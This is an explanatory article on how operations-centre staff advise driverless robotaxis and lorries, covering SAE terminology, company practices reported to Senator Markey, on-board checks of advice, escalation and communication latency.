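# Remote assistance and technical supervision of driverless vehicle fleets

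## What is remote assistance, and why do driverless cars need it?

Remote assistance is advice that a person in an operations centre sends to a driverless vehicle while it continues to drive itself. Operators of robotaxis (driverless taxis) and driverless lorries use it when the vehicle's software cannot determine what to do next.

Suppose a robotaxi carrying a passenger comes up behind a double-parked lorry that fills the lane. The only way past is across a solid centre line into the oncoming lane. The robotaxi stops and sends a request to the operations centre. A person there looks at its camera images, sees that the lorry is not about to move, and tells the robotaxi to go round. The robotaxi waits for a gap, crosses the line, passes the lorry and pulls back in, doing all the steering and braking itself.

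Barbara Wendling, who chaired the committee behind the industry's standard vocabulary, used almost the same case in an interview, SAE International's *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021). She also gave a second version, in which the person in the centre steers the vehicle round the obstacle with a joystick over a wireless link. Wendling classed the vehicle that takes instructions and makes the pass on its own as Level 4 of driving automation, and the one that needs the joystick as Level 3.

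### The basic terms

The levels come from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), which engineers call J3016. The standard from this engineers' association is voluntary, but companies and lawmakers have adopted its terms.

The driving task (or "dynamic driving task") is what a driver does from moment to moment in traffic: steering, accelerating and braking, watching the road, responding to what is on it, planning manoeuvres, and signalling with lights or horn. It excludes choosing the destination or departure time. An automated driving system is the hardware and software that together can perform the whole driving task on a sustained basis, though perhaps only under set conditions, such as in one district of a city, at low speeds or in fair weather.

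At Levels 0 to 2 a human does at least part of the driving task. From Level 3 upwards the system does all of it while switched on. At Level 3 a person must be ready to take over if a component fails or the vehicle reaches the edge of its set conditions. A Level 4 system must handle these situations without help, which in practice means bringing the vehicle to a minimal risk condition, a stable, stopped state that lowers the risk of a crash when the trip cannot or should not go on. A Level 5 system is not limited to set conditions.

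SAE International defines each level of driving automation by the role the designer intends for the system, regardless of how it actually performs, and leaves it to the manufacturer to determine the level. A Level 4 label therefore means that the manufacturer designed the vehicle to reach a safe stop unaided. Only evidence from the road can show how reliably it does so.

### Four remote jobs

Staff in an operations centre may do any of four jobs, sometimes from the same workstation: remote assistance, remote driving, continuous monitoring, and support for riders or dispatch. The jobs differ in what staff can change about the vehicle's behaviour.

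Section 3.23 of J3016 defines remote assistance as the "event-driven provision, by a remotely located human, of information or advice" to a driverless vehicle, so that it can continue its trip when it meets a situation its system cannot manage. "Event-driven" means that the assistant responds to a specific event, usually a request from the vehicle. The assistant can give the vehicle a new goal or path, but does not steer or brake.

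Seven American developers described how they apply this when they wrote in early 2026 to Edward Markey, a US senator who had asked about their remote staff. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, wrote that Aurora's driverless lorries act on a suggestion only when the system can find a safe way to do so. May Mobility wrote that its remote assistants suggest or approve driving choices that may take the vehicle outside its pre-approved behaviour. The robotaxi behind the lorry needs this kind of approval, because it can already steer round the lorry but lacks permission to cross the line.

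Remote assistance comes closest to driving when a person gives the vehicle a new path. Planning manoeuvres is part of the driving task, yet in one of SAE International's examples of assistance, a person supplies a path round roadworks. This counts as assistance only because the automated driving system still performs the complete driving task along that path, including deciding to brake for a cyclist who appears on it.

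Section 3.24 of the SAE International standard defines remote driving as the real-time performance of part or all of the driving task by a person at a distance, so someone who works only the brake in real time is a remote driver. A remote driver can overrule the automated driving system on steering and speed. Wendling's sorting by level is a little simpler than the standard, which allows a Level 4 vehicle to have a remote driver as an extra. In the standard's example, a delivery vehicle parks itself after a failure, and a remote driver then brings it back to its yard. The vehicle would be Level 3 if it relied on a person to deal with the failure itself. Among the seven companies, Tesla explains in its letter that it keeps remote driving as a last resort for its robotaxis, at no more than 10 miles per hour.

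Continuous monitoring means watching vehicles even when they have not requested help. Its effect on a vehicle's behaviour depends on what the watcher can do. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) rejects a popular comparison with aircraft dispatchers, who follow a flight for its whole duration, because the company's remote assistants only answer requests. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, told the senator in writing that its centre does monitor the fleet, but that staff step in only when a request arrives. In the vocabulary published by Britain's national standards body, BSI (2023), a person who watches in order to make an immediate safety-critical intervention is a remote driver. This seems sound, because if safety depends on the watcher noticing a hazard in time, the watcher is doing part of a driver's work, even without a steering wheel.

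The remaining work, rider and dispatch support, consists of putting vehicles into service, setting destinations and talking to passengers. It can change where and when the vehicle goes, or whether its doors open, but not how it deals with traffic. SAE International excludes choosing a destination and departure time from remote assistance, even when one person does both jobs. BSI's definition, by contrast, can include support for the people in the vehicle and for other road users. Company practice also varies. Tesla's remote staff can speak with riders, unlock doors and change a destination, while Waymo's handle requests that range from checking whether a cabin is clean to suggesting a path round an obstacle. A company's count of its remote assistants is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which of these jobs it includes.

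### Why a safe stop is not enough

A Level 4 vehicle can bring itself to a safe stop, called a minimal risk condition, but it still needs people because it may block others where it stops. The minimal risk condition concerns the risk of a crash, not obstruction, and SAE International expressly allows the vehicle to stop in its current path of travel.

If a robotaxi stops behind the lorry and stays there, it becomes a second obstacle. Traffic queues behind it, the passenger waits, and an ambulance coming up the same lane has two vehicles to get round. On a fast road, stopping in a live lane is dangerous in itself. Waymo has built a tool that lets specially trained staff prompt a stopped car to creep onto the shoulder of a high-speed road, though as of February 2026 it had used the tool only in training. Tesla justifies its low-speed remote driving as a way to move a badly placed car without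 waiting for a first responder or a company crew.

Remote assistance can also avoid the expense and delay of driving out to a stuck vehicle. AutoVision News' *AVSC Best Practice Defines Differences Between Remote Assistance & Remote Driving* presents this as the main purpose of remote assistance in its account of guidance from the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC), an industry group. Motional, another robotaxi developer, still sends field staff when remote help does not resolve the problem.

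Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who studies the safety of automated vehicles, told AutoVision News that remote assistance serves availability rather than safety, so frequent requests are a concern for the business and not for the public. He is right about who is responsible for avoiding a collision, but a stopped car can still endanger the public. A robotaxi blocking a fire engine, for example, may be safe for its passenger while putting the people waiting for the engine at risk.

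Koopman himself named an exception, a vehicle that should ask for help but does not because it is "driving confused without realizing it". Remote staff who only answer requests cannot help such a vehicle, however many of them there are. Several companies also told Senator Edward J. Markey that their vehicles pull over when the connection fails. In *Remote Back Seat Operators*, his office points out that this assumes the vehicle can find a safe place to stop without guidance. A Level 4 design must be able to do this by definition, but none of the companies' seven letters gives figures for how often the vehicles succeed.

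### What prompts a request

AVSC (2023) calls the conditions that lead a vehicle to ask for help "triggers". The usual ones are these:

- A blocked lane, as with the double-parked lorry. Motional gives the case of a congested pick-up area, where the remote assistant may suggest two lane changes in a row to reach the outer lane instead of waiting for the traffic to clear.
- Roadworks, especially ones that nobody announced. In AVSC's example, temporary markings lead onto the shoulder, where the vehicle may not normally drive, and the system seeks confirmation before following them.
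- Unusual traffic control, such as an odd road closure or improvised arrangements at a pick-up point.
- An object that the system cannot identify. SAE International's example is an empty bag that looks too large to drive over; a person recognises it on camera and tells the vehicle to proceed.
- An emergency scene. Motional's staff may direct a vehicle to move, or to stop somewhere safe, while they assess the situation.
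- A collision. At Waymo an alert goes to staff to confirm that one has occurred, and a specialist team in the United States deals with the police, the rider and the towing. The car's own system should pull over with or without the confirmation.

The automated driving system is responsible for avoiding an imminent crash, and Waymo states in its letter that requests for remote assistance are not meant to help with this. Waymo's vehicles send requests when they are stuck, and also when the system could proceed with confidence but might benefit from more context. The company reports that the system resolves the vast majority of its requests before a person answers.

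The reasons driverless cars need remote assistance change as their software improves. Motional reported in its March 2026 letter that unusual static obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 but now account for about 6%. The company credits better lane changing and obstacle avoidance.

Motional gave only shares, though, not totals. The fall from 90% to 6% could mean that obstacle requests dropped by more than 99% while all other requests stayed level, or that all other requests grew about 140-fold while obstacle requests stayed level. Motional's explanation suggests the first, but the figures aren't enough to tell whether its cars need less help overall. Nobody outside the companies can check, because all seven refused to tell the senator how often their remote staff step in. Motional's cars also typically run with a person on board supervising, according to the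 senator's office, so its experience may not apply to fleets with empty driver's seats.

### An American practice and a German office

In the United States, companies developed remote assistance themselves. The senator's office found that every operator relies on it, and no federal standard governs it. The common rules are voluntary. J3016 defines the vocabulary, AVSC's 2023 guidance covers how to carry out the work, and AVSC (2026), published that August, covers training. Companies also use different titles for workers who all fit SAE International's definition of a remote assistant. Zoox employs "tacticians" and Aurora employs "specialists". Motional told the senator that it has no remote assistance operators, but it described agents who approve plans and suggest paths.

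German law requires human oversight of driverless vehicles. The government's 2021 bill covers SAE Level 4 vehicles, which travel without a driver and bring themselves to a minimal risk condition when they reach their limits. Someone outside the vehicle must still be able to switch off its driving function and, where the developer has provided for it, approve an exceptional manoeuvre, such as crossing a solid line to pass a double-parked lorry. Section 1d(3) of the Road Traffic Act requires this *Technische Aufsicht*, or technical supervisor, to be a natural person, and other provisions set out the supervisor's duties. The supervisor's power to approve such a manoeuvre comes from the statute, whereas an American remote assistant who approves one is following company procedure.

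## What happens between a car's request for help and its next move?

A remote assistance session begins when a vehicle's software detects a situation it cannot resolve. The vehicle usually slows or stops and sends a request, which software passes to a remote assistant. The assistant looks at the scene and sends back an answer. The vehicle checks the answer against its current sensor data, then acts on it, delays or refuses. The session ends when the vehicle moves on, or when staff give up on remote help and send someone to collect it. Waymo told Senator Markey in a letter that it takes "a matter of seconds" on average to get from request to answer.

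### Detecting the problem

A robotaxi stuck behind a double-parked lorry must first recognise that it has a problem. A lorry waiting in traffic looks much like one whose driver has gone indoors with a parcel, but the robotaxi only needs to go around the parked one. A component fault is different because the vehicle can respond to it without advice from anyone. According to Motional's *Voluntary Safety Self-Assessment (VSSA)* (2026), monitors in the company's vehicles start a safe-stop manoeuvre when they detect a fault.

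If the software misses the problem, the car doesn't request help and no session takes place. *All Robotaxis Have Remote Drivers* (Koopman) attributes many robotaxi incidents to this failure. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reports a recall that fits Koopman's argument. In November 2026, Waymo recalled more than 4,400 cars after nearly a dozen incidents in which its robotaxis drove into closed freeway lanes. Wilkins does not say whether any of them had requested help, but the stated fault was poor recognition of closed lanes, and mistaking a closed lane for an open one would not trigger a request.

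### Waiting for an answer

The robotaxi has to stop behind the lorry anyway, so it loses little by waiting there for an answer. Until recently, vehicles normally stopped to get help. Rudin, Lettie and colleagues (2025) studied operations centres for MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, in *A Multi-Domain Review of Challenges and Lessons Learned for Scaling AV Operations*. Developers had indicated to them that vehicles requested, received and acted on assistance from a complete stop.

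The companies' 2026 letters suggest that cars don't always stop when they request help. Motional wrote that its sessions typically take place while the vehicle is stationary or moving very slowly. A Waymo car may have no reason to stop when it requests help but could confidently proceed without it.

Because stopping on a motorway is a poor way to wait for help, Rudin and colleagues suggest a "soft stop", in which a vehicle that detects an unknown object ahead slows down in stages while the remote assistant studies the scene. If no command arrives within a safe period, the vehicle pulls over and asks again. Similarly, Interiano wrote that Aurora's driverless lorries carry out a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway, if no specialist responds.

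The vehicle keeps driving or holds its position while it waits for an answer. If the situation resolves itself in the meantime, for example because the lorry driver comes back and pulls away, the robotaxi can continue without one.

### Finding a remote assistant

Operations centres match requests to people in two basic ways. In one, each remote assistant looks after a fixed set of vehicles and keeps track of them throughout the shift. In the other, requests from the whole fleet join a queue, and the next free assistant takes the one at the front. Rudin and colleagues also describe a mixture, in which a small team shares a set of vehicles and works through its own queue.

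Waymo and Tesla both put requests for help in a queue. Waymo's software matches a request only with someone trained and certified for that type of task, so the robotaxi's request to pass the lorry might skip a free assistant who is only allowed to check whether cabins are clean and go to one who is allowed to suggest paths. The assistant then returns to the general pool. Tesla's staff watch the queue but cannot connect to a vehicle at will, because internal software assigns the requests.

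A queue handles a burst of requests better, since any free assistant can take any request they are qualified for. The drawback is that whoever receives the lorry request has probably never seen that street before and must work out within seconds what is going on. An assistant with a fixed set of vehicles may already have watched the robotaxi turn into the street, but if two of those vehicles need help at once, one has to wait.

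Larger operators can also move work between centres. Zoox tracks how busy its staff are in real time and can transfer sessions to another centre, call in more people or reduce the number of robotaxis available. Waymo automatically reassigns work if a centre has an outage.

### Seeing the street

The remote assistant now needs to understand the scene. According to Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024), the company's staff can view live feeds from the car's exterior cameras, a three-dimensional picture of what the car perceives around it, and earlier footage. With the lorry, footage from half a minute ago might show the driver climbing down and walking off. An assistant who compares the three-dimensional picture with the video could also notice that the car has misjudged something.

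Several companies also show the assistant what the vehicle plans to do. Zoox wrote that its tacticians can see the automated driving system's sensor input, including sound, and its planned actions. A Motional vehicle sends a description of the situation and a proposed plan with its request. Motional's staff have access only to exterior sensors and cameras, so they cannot see or hear the passengers.

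Layout matters because the assistant has little time. Rudin and colleagues recommend putting the essential information in a single window with a clear statement of the problem. They also present a workstation that Schrank, Walocha, Brandenburg and Oehl proposed earlier. It has three monitors of live video above three more for vehicle details, incoming requests and a map, plus a touchscreen for setting waypoints or paths. An assistant who serves a whole fleet needs to be ready for much harder questions than one about a single lorry.

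Meanwhile, the passenger knows only that the car has stopped. Rudin and colleagues suggest that the in-car display should explain the pause, and that rider support staff might speak to the passenger if the pause becomes noticeable. At most companies, talking to passengers is a separate job from answering the car's requests for help.

### Types of answer

The answers differ in how directly they influence the vehicle's motion. The table applies each type to the lorry, from least to most direct.

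| Answer | What the remote assistant sends | What the vehicle still decides |
|---|---|---|
| Factual reply | "Yes, the lorry is parked." | Whether to pass at all, and the path, timing and speed |
| Approval of a proposed plan | Consent to cross the solid line as the vehicle has proposed | When to start, how fast to go, and whether to break off |
| New lane or route | An instruction to use another lane or another street | The exact path, when to change lanes or turn, and the speed |
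| Drawn path or waypoints | A line on the screen, or a series of points, leading round the lorry | Whether the path is safe to follow, when to start, and the speed and braking along it |

Waymo describes a similar progression, in which its staff can indicate that a lane is closed, request that the car use a particular lane or, in the most complex situations, propose a path. In the company's example of a factual question, a car encounters an unusual arrangement of cones at a construction site and sends a question about which lane they are meant to close. The reply contains no driving instruction, but it indirectly changes the car's path by ruling out a lane.

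Approving a plan is less work for the remote assistant than drawing a path, because the software has already planned the manoeuvre. Rudin and colleagues include cases where the vehicle offers several options, such as nearby places to drop off a passenger. But the assistant can choose only from what the vehicle offers. If the robotaxi's plan for passing the lorry would leave it stuck behind a skip further along the street, the assistant needs a way to suggest something else. Motional lets staff either approve the vehicle's plan or propose another.

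A technician does more of the planning when they draw a path for the car. NextDraft's *Me and My RC* quotes a *New York Times* description of a Zoox robotaxi that meets an unfamiliar construction zone. An alert appears on a technician's screen, and the technician uses the mouse to draw a line around the zone for the vehicle to follow.

A path from a remote assistant can also include permission to do something the car usually avoids. In one of Waymo's examples, a car on a narrow, blocked street needs to make room for a truck. Waymo's cars do not traditionally drive across private driveways, but with the remote assistant's guidance, this one uses a driveway to get out of the way.

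Guidance can also direct a vehicle to reverse. In June 2026 an empty Zoox robotaxi drove into the smoke of an active fire scene that had no cones around it, braked hard and stopped. It then reversed under a tactician's guidance, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), which Zoox filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator. The guidance helped the robotaxi leave the scene, but assistance that starts only after the vehicle detects a problem could not keep it from entering, because the software had not recognised the smoke in time.

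Remote staff can also give instructions that the vehicle hasn't requested. Rudin and colleagues describe a separate group of these, such as telling a vehicle to stop safely, changing its destination or marking an area for it to avoid. Small direct movements, such as Tesla's low-speed nudges or those made with Waymo's 2 mph shoulder tool, are closer to driving.

### Checking the answer on board

The vehicle evaluates the guidance it receives before acting on it. A footnote in Waymo's letter describes an example from a video in the company's 2024 explainer. A remote assistant suggests a route, but the car waits because its sensors have detected a cyclist who will soon be in the way. Once the road clears, the car backs up to make space. The remote assistant then proposes that it rejoin the road, and it does.

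The same check would apply to the lorry. Suppose the assistant approves the pass while the oncoming lane is empty, and a cyclist comes round the corner before the robotaxi pulls out. The approval still stands, but the robotaxi waits for the cyclist to go by. If the lorry drives off in the meantime, the robotaxi no longer needs the approval and can continue in its own lane.

All seven companies told the senator that their vehicles would not follow unsafe advice, though they describe the check in different terms:

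- May Mobility's automated driving system must validate every suggestion, and can reject it, adjust it or delay it. The company also blocks expired commands. It lists this as a security measure, but it should also help to prevent a vehicle from acting on an old approval after the scene has changed.
- Motional's system evaluates the surroundings at the moment of execution and does not proceed if, for example, it detects an object in the planned path.
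- Waymo designed its system to refuse unsafe paths and validates this with each software release.
- Zoox has a separate collision checker, which runs its own perception and can veto a path that the main system has planned, according to The Next Web (2026).

A separate checker is valuable because a check that relies on the same perception as the planner can repeat the planner's mistakes, such as judging a path clear after failing to detect a cyclist. Zoox does not assume that its checks catch everything, though. The Next Web reports that the company includes mistakes by tacticians and failures of their tools in its overall estimate of risk.

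These checks work best against physical obstacles. A vehicle can measure whether a cyclist is in its path, but it has much less information for checking an answer about something it could not determine itself. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by US transport accident investigators, describes how a Waymo car sent a question about whether a school bus had its signals on, received a wrong "No" and drove past the bus. Senator Edward J. Markey's office believes this casts doubt on the companies' assurances.

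The doubt seems justified for factual replies. Zoox wrote that its robotaxi would not act on guidance that "conflicts with reality", but the vehicle can check guidance only against its own sensors and software, and it sent the question because those had left it uncertain. The doubt is weaker for a drawn path, where the vehicle can still detect anything in the way. Permission is an intermediate case. The robotaxi can check that the oncoming lane is empty before it crosses the solid line, but not whether the assistant was right to let it cross. None of the letters gives a figure for how often vehicles reject or delay advice, so the evidence for the check is mainly the companies' own descriptions.

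The remote assistant also needs to know the outcome. Rudin and colleagues recommend a display that shows unambiguously whether the vehicle can receive guidance, is acting on it or cannot carry it out safely. Without this display, an assistant who approved a pass could not tell whether the robotaxi was waiting for a cyclist or had refused, and might send a second instruction that made the situation worse.

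### How the companies' designs differ

The five designs below differ mainly in who watches the vehicles before a request arrives and how much of the plan the vehicle supplies.

Waymo separates driving from assistance most clearly, since its staff only answer requests from the car. Sessions are short, but the design relies heavily on the car to detect its own problems.

**Zoox** has tacticians who monitor the fleet but, the company says, step in only on request. In a letter about the company's exemption for demonstrating its vehicles, NHTSA states, based on Zoox's application, that the tacticians will monitor the operation "to ensure passenger and vehicle safety". This wording implies a wider role, because to ensure safety they would need some way to act on what they notice before the vehicle sends a request.

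**May Mobility** centres its sessions on choices outside the vehicle's pre-approved behaviour, such as crossing the solid line to pass the lorry. The company also refers to the rate at which its team "initiates sessions". This could mean that staff sometimes start a session without a request from the vehicle, or just be loose wording for answering requests.

**Motional's** vehicles send a proposed plan with the request, and staff mostly approve it or suggest another path. The company's letter covers sessions that the vehicle starts, but its job advertisement for a *Remote Vehicle Assistance Agent (RVA)* also lists monitoring vehicles on public roads and watching camera feeds. Part of the stated purpose is to make sure the cameras and vehicle are working properly, which is closer to checking equipment than to watching for hazards.

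**Aurora** applies the idea to long-distance lorries. Its specialists respond to triggers from a lorry with information or advice, for instance about an unusual road closure. Interiano compares them to the dispatchers who advise human lorry drivers. That comparison fits the work better than the one with aircraft dispatchers, which Waymo rejected.

### Why requests are not interventions

Judging a driverless fleet by how often its vehicles request help can be misleading, because most of Waymo's requests, for example, resolve themselves before anyone answers. The lorry ahead of the robotaxi might move off while the request is still in the queue, or a few more seconds of observation might be enough for the software to settle the question.

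Many of the remaining requests may also have little effect on the car's next move. Some are about the state of the cabin rather than driving. Others are for extra context when the car could already proceed, so the answer may only confirm what it was about to do.

A fleet can send far more requests than the number of times remote assistants change what a vehicle does. Suppose a hypothetical fleet sends 1,000 requests in a day. The vehicles resolve 800 unaided, and remote assistants answer the other 200. Of those answers, 120 confirm what the vehicle would have done anyway, the vehicles reject 5, and the remaining 75 change the vehicle's behaviour. The fleet's owner could publish 1,000 requests, 200 answers or 75 changes as the record for that day.

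Design choices also affect the number of requests. A system that sends requests early gives the remote assistant more time, but more of those requests turn out to be unnecessary. A company could reduce its count by making its vehicles wait longer before sending a request, even if their driving did not improve.

A count of requests from vehicles can also understate human influence. In Waymo's cyclist example, the assistant made at least two proposals during what may have been a single session. The count would also omit instructions that staff initiate, such as an order to stop.

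Older figures are similarly confusing. In the letter that prompted the companies' replies, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey cited an anonymous former Waymo remote operator, who reportedly said in 2021 that he had to "disengage" the driving system and intervene about 30 times a day. Waymo had publicly reported only 21 disengagements in 2020, over more than 600,000 miles. The senator's office said the reason for the discrepancy was unclear. The two figures may cover different events, since an official total of disengagements need not include every time a worker helped a car.

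Waymo argues that the raw number of requests is not material to understanding how its system performs. That objection is fair, but the senator had also asked what proportion of sessions led to human input that altered the vehicle's driving plan. That figure would have addressed most of the objection, but Waymo also withheld it as confidential business information. The company said that requests per mile have fallen materially over time, but did not give a rate.

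### When advice is not enough

Sometimes the remote assistant cannot get the vehicle moving. For instance, the lorry's crew might be unloading a piano across the oncoming lane while other cars box the robotaxi in from behind. Motional's staff can ask a supervisor in the same building for help, and the company may then send a field crew. Waymo's stopped cars can often resume by themselves, but its roadside assistance team sometimes has to retrieve one manually.

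Collisions and other serious events go to more specialised staff. At Waymo, collisions go to the Event Response Team, made up of the company's most senior and experienced remote assistants. They deal with the people at the scene and collect photographs, police reports and sensor logs for regulators.

Escalation can give the remote assistant tasks that have little to do with advising a car. Santa Monica Daily Press' *Federal safety board releases preliminary findings in Waymo student collision* reports that a Waymo car stopped in its lane almost immediately after striking a student near a school. A remote assistant in Michigan called 911 and later directed the car to move to the kerb.

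Field crews take time to arrive, and some emergencies can't wait for them. When a Waymo robotaxi blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting in Austin, Texas, a police officer got into the car and drove it out of the way, as Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) reports. Zoox's plan for emergency responders (2025) provides a telephone line and a support team that can come to the scene, in addition to the remote staff. Rudin and colleagues recommend stationing recovery crews near where vehicles are most likely to need them, particularly if a lost connection could leave a vehicle without remote help.

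### Records and their reuse

Five of the seven companies described in some detail how they review sessions, and the other two, Nuro and Zoox, also keep logs. Aurora starts recording as soon as a specialist opens the remote assistance software, and it links the session to that person's user identity. Its safety organisation must analyse any crash that happens during an active session. Waymo logs every interaction between an assistant and a vehicle and audits the logs regularly. Tesla audits a selection of sessions each week.

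A useful record has to show what the remote assistant saw, what the assistant sent and what the vehicle did next. An investigator who knows only that an assistant approved passing a lorry can't judge whether the approval was reasonable without seeing what was on the assistant's screen. May Mobility writes its assistants' proposals into the vehicle's log, creates tickets for reviewing them and records the assistants' screens throughout their shifts. After a session ends, the company does not keep the raw data that the vehicle streamed to the assistant, so the screen recording may be the best evidence of what the assistant could see.

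Companies use these records to train remote assistants. When May Mobility finds a session that an assistant could have handled better, it builds a training simulation of the event and reviews the case with the assistant. Waymo's trainees also practise on playbacks of real events.

Sessions can also help train the software. Motional wrote that human-reviewed path plans, together with the vehicle's data from the time, can become high-confidence training data. The aim is to reduce the need for assistance and to apply the lessons from one vehicle's session across the whole fleet. The session with the lorry would yield a recording of the street, a path round the obstacle and a human's judgement that the path was acceptable. With enough such examples, the software might get better at distinguishing a parked lorry from one waiting in traffic. The company would still have to decide whether its vehicles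 may cross a solid line without human approval.

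## How long do messages take, and when does delay become dangerous?

A message between a driverless car and an operations centre usually takes between a tenth and a third of a second. A complete answer takes seconds, because a person has to look at the scene and decide. These delays matter little when a robotaxi has already stopped behind a double-parked lorry, but both would matter a great deal if the person had to prevent a collision.

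Latency is the time a message takes in one direction. Response time is how long the vehicle waits for an answer after sending a request, so it also includes the wait for a free remote assistant and the time that person needs to think. Suppose a robotaxi's request takes 250 milliseconds to arrive and then waits two seconds in a queue. An assistant spends four seconds on it, and the answer takes another 250 milliseconds to return. The response time is 6.5 seconds, of which transmission accounts for only half a second. Halving the latency would reduce the total to 6.25 seconds.

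### Where the time goes

The most detailed delay measurements come from remote driving, because researchers in that field care about every part of the delay. Provost, Hawlader and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Latency Measurement Methodology for Connected and Autonomous Vehicle Teleoperation*, timed the full loop on a research car in Luxembourg. They attached motion sensors to the remote steering wheel and to the car's own wheel. When the car's wheel began to turn, a lamp lit up in front of its camera, and a light sensor on the remote driver's screen detected the light. The median loop time was 498 ms over a commercial 5G network and 516 ms over 4G.

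The researchers then divided the 5G average of 499 ms into stages:

| Stage | Approximate time |
|---|---|
| Camera captures the image and delivers it to the car's computer | 120 ms |
| Car's computer prepares the video for sending | 39 ms |
| Mobile network carries the video | 15 ms |
| Remote station processes the video | 10 ms |
| Screen shows it | 8 ms |
| Remote station reads the driver's steering wheel | 5 ms |
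| Computers at both ends process the command | 20 ms |
| Mobile network carries the command | 10 ms |
| Car's steering responds | 270 ms |

The network accounts for about 5% of the total delay. The camera and steering together account for nearly 400 ms, although Provost and colleagues estimated both by subtracting the other stages from the total. They tested a stationary car in a car park, so their figures do not cover a moving car switching between masts.

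With remote assistance, slow steering matters less because the car's own software steers and can allow for the lag. The time a person takes to perceive and decide adds more delay, and the table leaves it out. That time can be longer for a remote assistant, who may be seeing the street for the first time, than for a remote driver, who makes small corrections continuously.

The route through the network can also add delay. *5G Network Architecture and Configuration Choices to Support Teleoperated Driving at Scale* (2026) models the path messages take through the radio link and the mobile operator's transport and core networks. In the model, latency is higher and more variable when messages reach the control centre over the internet than when the centre is hosted within the mobile operator's network.

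### The figures given to Senator Markey

In February 2026 Senator Markey asked seven companies how long it takes for a human to begin dealing with a vehicle's request, and how long the vehicle then takes to act on the human's input. He asked for the average and the worst case for each centre. Together these times would have approximated the response time, but the companies that gave numbers mostly gave latency. Only Waymo described its overall response time, which it said averaged "a matter of seconds", and it gave no worst case.

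The following figures come from the companies' letters and from later correspondence that the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey summarised.

| Company | Typical latency | Worst case | What the typical figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, US centres | 150 ms | None published | Median, one way |
| Waymo, centres abroad | 250 ms | None published | Median, one way |
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms | 500 ms | General range, vehicle to centre |
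| Nuro | 200 ms | None published | One way, type of average not stated |
| Motional | 300 ms to the centre, 80 ms back | None published | Each direction separately, type of average not stated |
| Zoox | None published | 333 ms | – |
| Aurora | None published | None published | – |
| Tesla | None published | None published | – |

We cannot rank the companies from these numbers. Waymo's figure is a median, so half of its messages take longer than 150 or 250 ms, but the median does not show how much longer. Zoox's figure is a worst case, which is not comparable to a median, and it is unclear whether "worst" means the slowest message on record or, say, the slowest one in a thousand.

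Reported delays also depend on when each company starts and stops timing. Motional's messages to the centre take almost four times as long as messages back to the vehicle, perhaps because the first figure includes preparing and displaying video, while the second covers only a short instruction. A company that timed short data messages in both directions could report shorter delays than Motional even if its link were no faster.

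May Mobility is the only company with both a typical and a worst-case latency figure. Its worst case is roughly four times its typical latency, so an average alone would greatly understate the longest delays. Engineers call this variation in latency jitter. *Driving Through the Network* (Trautmannsheimer, Azab and Diermeyer, 2026) cites urban tests of 4G in the United States with an average latency of 81.9 ms and a standard deviation of 29.5 ms, and a separate measurement of up to 358 ms.

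Waymo and the senator's office disagree about whether distance matters. Waymo wrote that its American centres have the same latency to its vehicles despite being more than 1,000 miles apart, and that the network route matters far more than physical distance. The senator's office replied that Waymo's own figure for its overseas centres is two-thirds, or 100 ms, higher. Both can be right, because light travels about 200 km per millisecond in optical fibre. A 12,000 km cable would add around 60 ms each way, which would explain much of the gap, while 1,000 miles would add only about 8 ms.

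### How far the car travels in the meantime

The distance a vehicle covers during a delay is its speed multiplied by the delay. At 50 km/h, or 13.9 metres per second, a car travels about 3.5 metres in 250 ms. The table gives distances for other speeds and for a reply that takes five seconds, used here as an example of "a matter of seconds".

| Speed | 250 ms one way | 500 ms round trip | 5 s reply |
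|---|---|---|---|
| 2 mph (3.2 km/h) | 0.2 m | 0.4 m | 4.5 m |
| 10 mph (16 km/h) | 1.1 m | 2.2 m | 22 m |
| 50 km/h | 3.5 m | 7 m | 69 m |
| 100 km/h | 7 m | 14 m | 139 m |

If a child steps into the road 20 metres ahead of a robotaxi travelling at 50 km/h, the car will reach the child in 1.4 seconds unless it brakes. A remote assistant who took five seconds to reply would be too late even if messages travelled instantly, so the car has to detect the child and brake by itself.

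The robotaxi behind the lorry is stationary while it waits, so a five-second reply delays the passenger by five seconds. Even a minute would be mainly a nuisance to the passenger and the traffic behind. This is why Waymo, whose cars remain responsible for avoiding collisions, can tolerate a 250 ms delay from its overseas centres.

The same arithmetic helps to explain the low speed limits on more direct forms of control. At 2 mph, the speed of Waymo's shoulder tool, a car travels about 20 cm during a 250 ms delay. Tesla's remote staff can take control only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less, and cannot then exceed 10 mph. At 10 mph, the car travels more than two metres during a half-second round trip, which is a long way when a parked car or a pedestrian is close by.

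### Experiments on delayed driving

The senator's office wrote that a latency of only 300 ms can make remote driving dangerous, citing a 2019 experiment led by Stefan Neumeier at a technical university in Ingolstadt, Germany. The paper on that experiment, reprinted in full in *Enabling Teleoperated Driving in Everyday’s Traffic Scenarios* (Neumeier, 2023), supports a narrower conclusion.

Neumeier's team tested 28 licensed drivers, none trained in remote driving, in a simulator with three screens, a steering wheel and pedals. They drove a slalom between pylons, followed a winding road and parked between cars, with no other traffic. The simulator delayed the picture and the driver's commands by 0, 150 or 300 ms each, so the added round-trip delay was 0, 300 or 600 ms. The equipment contributed about another 67 ms.

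The effects depended on the task:

- **Slalom:** The median speed fell from 20.1 km/h with no added delay to 17.9 km/h at 300 ms and 14.9 km/h at 600 ms. Drivers already made significantly sharper steering movements at 300 ms, but their lane keeping became significantly worse only at 600 ms.
- **Winding road:** Drivers braked harder at 300 ms, but did not drive significantly slower or wander more within the lane. At 600 ms they did both.
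- **Parking:** At about 4 km/h, neither delay made a significant difference to any of the measures.

Drivers also found the work harder. The median score for overall workload rose from 4.5 with no added delay to 7.5 at 300 ms and 13 at 600 ms.

In Neumeier's experiment, people drove more slowly and less accurately as the delay grew. Neumeier concluded that a round trip below 300 ms should be sufficient for skilled and trained remote drivers, but this is a judgement, since none of the participants had such training. The experiment also included no traffic, so it could not show at what delay remote driving becomes dangerous.

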